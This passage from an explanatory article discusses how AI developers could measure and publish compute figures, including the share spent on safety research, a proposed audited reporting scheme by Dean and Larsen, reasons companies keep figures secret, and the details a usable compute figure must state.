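The two categories can overlap, because an AI system can do safety research. A one-week share can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a company uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute on safety. If it then starts a training run that uses another 50 units, the safety share falls to 4% even though the company hasn't cut safety work. Another developer might report 10% only because it defines safety more broadly.

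Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders could check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access to its internal systems and data so that they can verify such figures.

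Romeo Dean, who wrote the *AI 2027* compute forecast, and Thomas Larsen have a more detailed plan. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to slow AI development by having companies move computing away from research that makes models more capable. To show that a company has done so, they propose four steps:

1. The company logs the accelerator-hours of every job, along with details such as the chip type, the time, the owner and the data.
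2. It converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sorts the jobs by purpose and estimates how much of its capacity is idle.
3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, conversion ratios, likely errors and a random sample of projects that it says don't make models more capable.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

In one made-up example, a company uses 64% of its computing for research on capabilities, 4% for other research and 19% for serving customers. Another 7% is idle, 4% runs systems that watch for misuse, and 2% serves customers while producing material for later training.

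The conversion ratios matter because a company may use different chips for different work. Suppose it uses a million GB200-hours for research and a million Rubin-hours to serve customers. Under Epoch AI's 8-bit rule, research accounts for 22% of the total (2.53 million of 11.4 million H100-equivalent hours). Under the 16-bit rule, the share is 39%. If the company published its ratios, readers could tell which rule it used, but they would also need the hours for each type of chip to recalculate the shares.

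The sample of projects is a good check on large false claims. Dean and Larsen suggest sampling 30 projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If the company makes 30 independent draws, a project with 10% of the compute in this group has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, while a project with 1% has only a 26% chance.

Accelerator-hours suit this kind of report because companies can record them without knowing a job's utilization or counting its operations. They don't replace a FLOP total for a model, because an inefficient job can use many accelerator-hours and do little arithmetic. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving the figures to financial reports or another channel with real penalties for false statements.

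### Why developers keep the figures secret

Developers mainly worry about helping competitors. A rival that knows how much compute a model took can work out how efficient its developer is, and may learn that it could match the model without buying more chips. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even a rough upper limit put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret.

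Another argument for withholding compute figures is security, since information that helps a competitor could also help a government or criminal group build a dangerous model. OpenAI cited both safety and competition when it withheld GPT-4's compute. The two reasons are hard to separate in practice. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

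This is a good reason to withhold training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold a single FLOP total, since nobody could work out how to build the model from it. Developers can also give exact figures to a regulator in confidence and publish rounded ones.

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at Our World in Data, argues that companies already calculate their training compute for regulators and could publish it immediately. She wants to know whether AI is improving mainly because of more compute or better methods. Chip factories and power grids limit how quickly compute can grow, but methods could improve much faster. One reader objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways, but adopting the EU's counting rules for public figures would solve much of that problem.

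### What a usable figure must state

The EU's rules cover only training compute. A figure for chips or power needs other details, and a missing one can change its meaning by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* has a typical example from November 2026, a short summary saying that Broadcom's TPU shipments had reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. The table compares it with the details that readers need:

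| Detail | What to state | Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Work, speed, time, chips or power; stock or additions | Chips shipped in one quarter, so additions |
| Date | The day or period | Third quarter of 2026, without saying whether it follows the calendar or Broadcom's financial year |
| Chip | Type and number | About 800,000 TPUs, but not which versions |
| Number format | 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit | Not stated; Epoch AI's usual rule is 8-bit |
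| Dense or sparse | Which peak | Not stated; the usual rule is dense |
| Utilization | Measured or assumed, and against which peak | Not needed for a total based on peak speed |
| Scope | What the total includes and leaves out | TPUs shipped by Broadcom, whether or not they are running |
| Power | IT or facility | Not stated, and needed only to convert the total into gigawatts |
| Error range | A range and how likely it is to be right | None |

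The summary is still fairly informative, because it gives both the number of chips and their total in H100-equivalents. But readers can't check the conversion without knowing the versions, and they can't tell how much of the reported doubling could be estimation error. The date matters too, because Broadcom's third quarter ends about two months before the calendar one. If shipments doubled every quarter, a two-month difference would change the quarterly rate by a factor of about 1.6.
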